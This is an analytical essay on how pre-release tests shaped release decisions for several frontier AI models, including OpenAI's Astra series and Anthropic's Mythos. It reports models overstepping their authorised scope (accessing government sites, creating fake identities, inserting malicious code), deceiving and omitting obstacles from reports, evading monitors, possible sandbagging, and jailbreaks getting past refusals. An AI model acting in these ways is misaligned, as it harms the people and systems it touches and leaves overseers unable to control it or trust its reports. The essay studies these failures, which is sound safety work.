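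OpenAI had already tightened its controls because Astra might be Critical, so confirming that rating would mostly have left them in place. A finding that Astra fell below that level could have allowed a release with lighter safeguards. OpenAI did not say what it would have done in that case, but later in September it released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that it rated one level lower, at High, with the same safeguards as the previous generation. This suggests that the rating affected which safeguards OpenAI applied, so the extra tests could have changed how it released Astra.

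Public benchmarks were not enough to settle the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

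The strongest evidence came from letting Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to give the model any ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained control of the operating system within 12 hours.

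Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were less clear. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Those seven failures are weak evidence of inability, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, whereas even one successful attack proves an ability. But the framework's definition refers to "many" hardened systems and the laboratory work covered two, so OpenAI still had to use judgement.

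OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it might be dangerous. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, said that a temporary pause by one company would not be enough to keep humans in charge, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical, and the company released it two days later. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating calls for stronger safeguards but does not forbid release. Once the tests had settled the rating, the release decision depended on whether the safeguards worked.

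The evidence on Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, was encouraging but incomplete. In a test using jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten such prompts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from Astra. That overstates the danger in practice, because the test left out the filters that OpenAI adds to the finished product. Four outside firms tested the model with those filters and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. However, OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

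That search is the clearest example of testing that led to a change before release. One part of the automated work used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard chip, counting only the computing for the model under test. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, which is small compared with the harm that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent.

Another worrying result, reported in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), was that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. OpenAI still released the model, with those monitors as one of its safeguards. It argued that the evasion appeared mainly in tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The company did not say how much evasion would have been too much.

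Outsiders can't tell how long the extra testing delayed the release. OpenAI reported delaying parts of the work over several weeks, and the release came 27 days after the August announcement. But no planned release date was public, and OpenAI spent some of the time on security and new safeguards. A test that ran alongside that work may have added no delay.

The restrictions also hindered legitimate users. Defenders write attacks to prove that flaws are real and decide which to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Fortune (2026) noted that the model might misclassify a request to find and fix a flaw as an attempted attack. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, so most defenders had to wait for that access.

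OpenAI also released the model in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and then, within days, to paying customers and software developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). An obvious fault could show up in a few days, but that is too little time to learn much about rare harm.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the need for a better model

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether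 it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions.

OpenAI already had a launch planned, so these results plainly affected its decision. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave up a model that people had expected to be much better at working without human help. The benefit and the fault may have been closely connected. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) described a model that had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

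OpenAI could have tested the model again before dropping it, but in the running example, a clear result from repeating the same test is not enough to justify releasing a flagged model. For a clear result to justify release, a second test with the same 90% specificity would need a sensitivity of about 95%. A developer that can repair or replace the model will usually do better to spend its time on that than on another test.

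More evidence would have been useful if OpenAI had doubted the test results. A model may break rules in a test because it has correctly identified the situation as simulated, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in the British government's exercises. None of the reports on GPT-6.1 mentions such a doubt. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation.

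Users could continue with GPT-6 Astra, so dropping its successor lost only the difference in benefit between the two models. Having an older model to fall back on can justify caution on fairly weak evidence. Suppose an older model in the running example already provided 35 of the 50 units of benefit. Restricting a safe new model would then lose only 15 units, and the action threshold would fall from 4.8% to about 1.5%. This assumes the new model's extra danger is unchanged, which seems reasonable when it does worse than the older model on the behaviour in question.

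News reports differed on whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. A delay would suggest that OpenAI still expected to release the same model after more tests or a repair. According to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a brief summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, the company planned to investigate the failures, strengthen its monitoring and use the underlying model for further research. The next Astra it released was GPT-6.2, seven weeks later.

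An improved model also needs new tests. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not fix the cause, and he wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. Training against a test also makes it less useful for judging the next version, because a dangerous model may learn to pass it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that agents working in groups can behave in ways that testing each one alone would not predict. Repeating the original evaluations on a single agent would miss that danger.

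The release of GPT-6.2 makes it harder to tell which faults OpenAI considers too serious for release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two faults in GPT-6.1, but OpenAI still released GPT-6.2. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or GPT-6.1's tendency to act without permission may have mattered more. Baronchelli noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm.

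Dropping the model was probably right, given the reported results and the availability of its predecessor. Some commentators still objected that a private company had decided alone. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the outcome but argued that companies should not be responsible for such choices, and Barez called for independent oversight. A regulator would have needed the test results and the power to stop the October launch if OpenAI had gone ahead.

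### GPT-6.2 Astra and a finding that led to a repair

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and four days later reported a problem involving a benchmark on DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order check orders for dangerous sequences, and the benchmark tests whether an AI agent would help someone get past those checks. An early variant of the model, tested without its biological filters, refused only 2.1% of the benchmark's requests, while earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused them all.

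SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help. That reduced the direct risk, but a user could still apply the method to a dangerous sequence. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November, and the new variant refused every request even without the filters. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

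The versions with the full set of production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so an ordinary user would probably not have received this help even without the change. The finding mattered because a jailbreak might bypass the filters, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's own refusals would be the main remaining protection.

This test led to a repair, which can make a test valuable even when the release goes ahead. It isn't known whether OpenAI would have released the early variant without SecureBio's report, and OpenAI might have found the problem itself. According to Mowshowitz, the company adjusted how readily the model refused high-risk requests after seeing that the model had become easier to jailbreak. If OpenAI would have made the same repair anyway, SecureBio's work only made it happen sooner or gave the company more confidence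 in it.

There is no public sign that the finding delayed the launch. The release came only 18 days after SecureBio's first report, and the repair and a second round of testing took place in that time. If the launch date was already fixed, the early result was especially useful because it gave OpenAI time to act, whereas the same finding in the final report would have left OpenAI four days.

The new variant got its perfect result on the benchmark that exposed the fault, so Barez's warning about GPT-6.1 applies here too. OpenAI could have trained the model to refuse this kind of request without making it better at refusing others. A good result on a different set of requests would be better evidence of a general fix.

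SecureBio also measured how much GPT-6.2 Astra knew about biology. It found no distinct jump in ability, and the scores changed no known decision. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Experts score about 22%. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on a test about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. A variant with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% at evading DNA screening, compared with 72.8% for the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra.

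OpenAI already applied its safeguards for High biological capability, so another score far above the experts' was not going to change much. A large jump could have been evidence that the model was close to Critical, which would have required stronger protection. Nobody could rule out such a jump before the tests, so they may well have been worth running. However, a benchmark on which a model already scores nearly three times as high as experts is not the best way to look for one. On harder tasks, such as designing something new, more of the possible results could change the rating.

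Mowshowitz doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident, partly because the model might have hidden some of its ability. SecureBio's variant without safeguards solves the problem of refusals, but a model could still answer badly on purpose. If that was a serious possibility, further training on the test's questions would have been more useful than another ordinary benchmark, because such training restored the hidden abilities of the sandbagging models described earlier.

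### Claude Mythos Preview and restriction before general release

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in hacking ability. The company gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. Another test confirming the ability would not have changed the decision. A test could have led to a wider release only if it showed that the ability was much less useful to attackers than it seemed, or that safeguards could stop attackers from using it.

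In June, after the decision, the research group Epoch AI addressed the first possibility in an independent review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Knowing this earlier probably would not have changed Anthropic's decision. Attackers can exploit flaws that other people have found, including those they learn about from published fixes, so a jump in exploitation alone is a good reason for caution.

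On 9 June, Anthropic moved to a wider release by launching Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. One of the company's product managers told Axios that it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. Ordinary users did not get the full hacking ability, so access was still restricted, but more mildly than before.

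During the two months of restriction, most users went without the model's other benefits, such as better help with ordinary programming. Anthropic has not estimated the value of what they lost. The restriction gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use a similar model. In the game that Landolt and colleagues studied, the better choice for Mythos was a head start of at least 12 weeks. Anthropic's defenders had only about eight or nine weeks before the June launch, but they kept an advantage afterwards for as long as the new safeguards worked.

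Choosing trustworthy users does little about what a model might do on its own. By August, the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Axios reported that most came from Mythos 5, the preview's successor. A company that restricts a model to trusted users still has a reason to test the model's propensities, because a model that exceeds its permissions could harm a vetted bank or software maker.

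### OpenAI's open-weight model and a release that nobody could undo

In July 2025, OpenAI was about to publish the weights of a language model. Sam Altman postponed the launch to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, pointing out that weights cannot be recalled once they are out. At that stage, OpenAI could still cancel the release based on the test results.

OpenAI had to find out what its open-weight model could do after someone had removed its safeguards, because the company could not control what people did with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a well-equipped criminal might, and then compared it with other models. Testing only the original model would not have measured what a modified version could do.

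Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. It was only slightly better at some biology tasks than models whose weights were already public. The researchers wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release. The comparison with other public models helped show how much harm withholding this one could prevent, which was probably not much if criminals could already download something almost as useful.

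OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. In the meantime, developers had to use other open models, including Kimi K2, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The delay was probably worthwhile, since the tests could have revealed a danger and OpenAI could not have withdrawn the weights once they were published. But the company did not publish an estimate of what was lost by waiting, or say in advance how capable the retrained model would have to be for OpenAI to cancel the release.

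### What the companies leave unpublished

These five cases became public because a company delayed or changed a release, or let an outside group publish its findings. Evaluations that leave a launch unchanged attract less attention, and many take place inside companies. The cases therefore can't show how often another test is worth running. They do show that a result can affect more than whether a model is released or restricted. It can also change the safeguards, who gets access, or whether engineers repair the model or replace it.

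A test's value when it is chosen depends on what it might find. SecureBio's refusal test revealed a fault and its virology test did not, so the refusal test looks more useful in hindsight. But earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in the refusal test, so someone choosing between evaluations in October might reasonably have expected it to find nothing.

OpenAI publishes enough about some evaluations to show which results would have mattered. For a biology test about how coronaviruses enter cells, it set a threshold of 0.75 as a sign of possible Critical ability, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.42 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45, so neither was close. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary and difficult to set, but a rough number is much more useful than a statement that a model fell below the threshold.

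Crossing a published threshold can also visibly change what a developer does. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to help develop better AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and further checks of the model's behaviour. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for acknowledging the result, but did not expect these measures to be enough if they were ever badly needed.

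The reasoning behind the final decision is harder to examine. An internal report on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards informed the recommendation by OpenAI's safety advisers and the decision by its leaders. The public received a summary that left out details that might help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep some of the report private, but it does not apply to the planned release date, the expected loss from each week of delay, or the result that would have stopped the launch.

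Later events will supply only some of this missing information. If GPT-6 Astra causes serious harm, people will learn that its safeguards were inadequate. But because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will find out how much harm it would have done, or whether OpenAI needed to drop it.
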